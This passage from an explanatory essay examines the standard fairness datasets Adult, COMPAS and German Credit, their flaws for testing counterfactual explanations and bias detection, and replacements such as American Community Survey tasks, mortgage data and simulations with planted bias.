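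A method can score well on a benchmark and still produce useless explanations. Ahmed and colleagues specify that age group, race and sex must stay fixed on COMPAS, yet with the linear model, four methods changed all seven features for every defendant and scored 100% for success. If the seven include the fixed features, as the description of the data suggests, those methods did not apply the restriction. The average distance between their original and altered records was between 0.32 and 0.66, but switching a single yes-or-no entry from 0 to 1 would produce a distance of at least 1. Most of the altered records must therefore contain fractional values for categories, like the race values of 0.3 that Wachter and colleagues had to fix in 2017.

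Adult and COMPAS are also useful for a first check on methods for detecting bias, because both datasets are widely known to contain it. A method that found no difference between men and women in Adult would be suspect. But a researcher can't tell from the unequal incomes of 1994 how much a particular random forest relies on sex, or for which women. If two methods meant to measure the same thing give different results, at least one is wrong, and Adult has no ground truth to show which.

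Researchers can create a correct answer to score against by planting the bias themselves, as Goethals and colleagues did in their test on bank customers. With Adult, they can keep the realistic records, generate labels from a known rule that includes a known penalty for women, and train a model on those labels.

### Newer data

Ding and colleagues built their replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. The new data cover every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018 and come with five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance. The income task has data on 1.66 million people for 2018, and researchers can choose other income thresholds.

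Some of what people believed from Adult held up. With the $50,000 threshold, a model trained on the 1994 data recognised 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones. On the 2018 data the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, despite about 30 times as many records. (The comparison isn't exact, because $50,000 bought much less in 2018, and around 37% of people in the new data earned more than that.)

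Other results depended on where the data came from. Adjusting the model to give white and Black people equal shares of high-income predictions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model adjusted in one state could give unequal shares again when used in another. The gaps varied much less from year to year. Adult provides only one national sample, and a single figure from it can hide all of this variation.

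The findings about counterfactual explanations have been checked this way far less. The 13 women whose predictions flipped, the scores based on guessed sex and the higher burdens for women all come from the 1994 records. Repeating these analyses on the new data would be fairly easy because the features are similar, and running the same audit in 50 states would show whether the results are stable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which studies fair classification, sensibly used three of the new census tasks alongside the old standard datasets. The two 2026 recourse papers, by Yahyati and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues, still used the old Adult dataset.

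The census tasks also lack a decision, because they too describe people's circumstances. Mortgage applications are better for this purpose, since a lender decided on each one. When Popoola and Sheppard tested models on applications from 2024, they again found many matched pairs that received the same prediction for different reasons, so at least that result doesn't depend on Adult.

German Credit, the third standard dataset, also has problems. It concerns real loans, but from the 1970s, and one value in its column for sex and marital status covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from it. This undermines several results on the dataset, including Sokol and Flach's example of a rejected woman who would have had a different outcome as a man. Ahmed and colleagues test whether advice lasts by using South German Credit, a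 corrected release of the same data, as a "future" population, so they may be partly measuring the correction of old coding errors.

COMPAS is harder to replace. The New York prison-release data that Cheon and colleagues used have more features and cover more people, but the outcome is still rearrest. Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal justice data as a generic example, though they don't want researchers to abandon it. They suggest working with people who know how a particular court operates. For papers that only need to demonstrate a method, they recommend a well-designed simulation.

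Unlike an arrest file, a simulation can record offences and arrests separately. A researcher could generate people's conduct, let simulated police arrest one group more often, train a model on the arrests and check whether "fewer priors" means less crime or less policing for each person. Because the researcher also invents the police, the result would show whether a method can detect that kind of bias, but not how much of it there was in Broward County. Finding that out would take evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest, such as surveys of victims or offenders.
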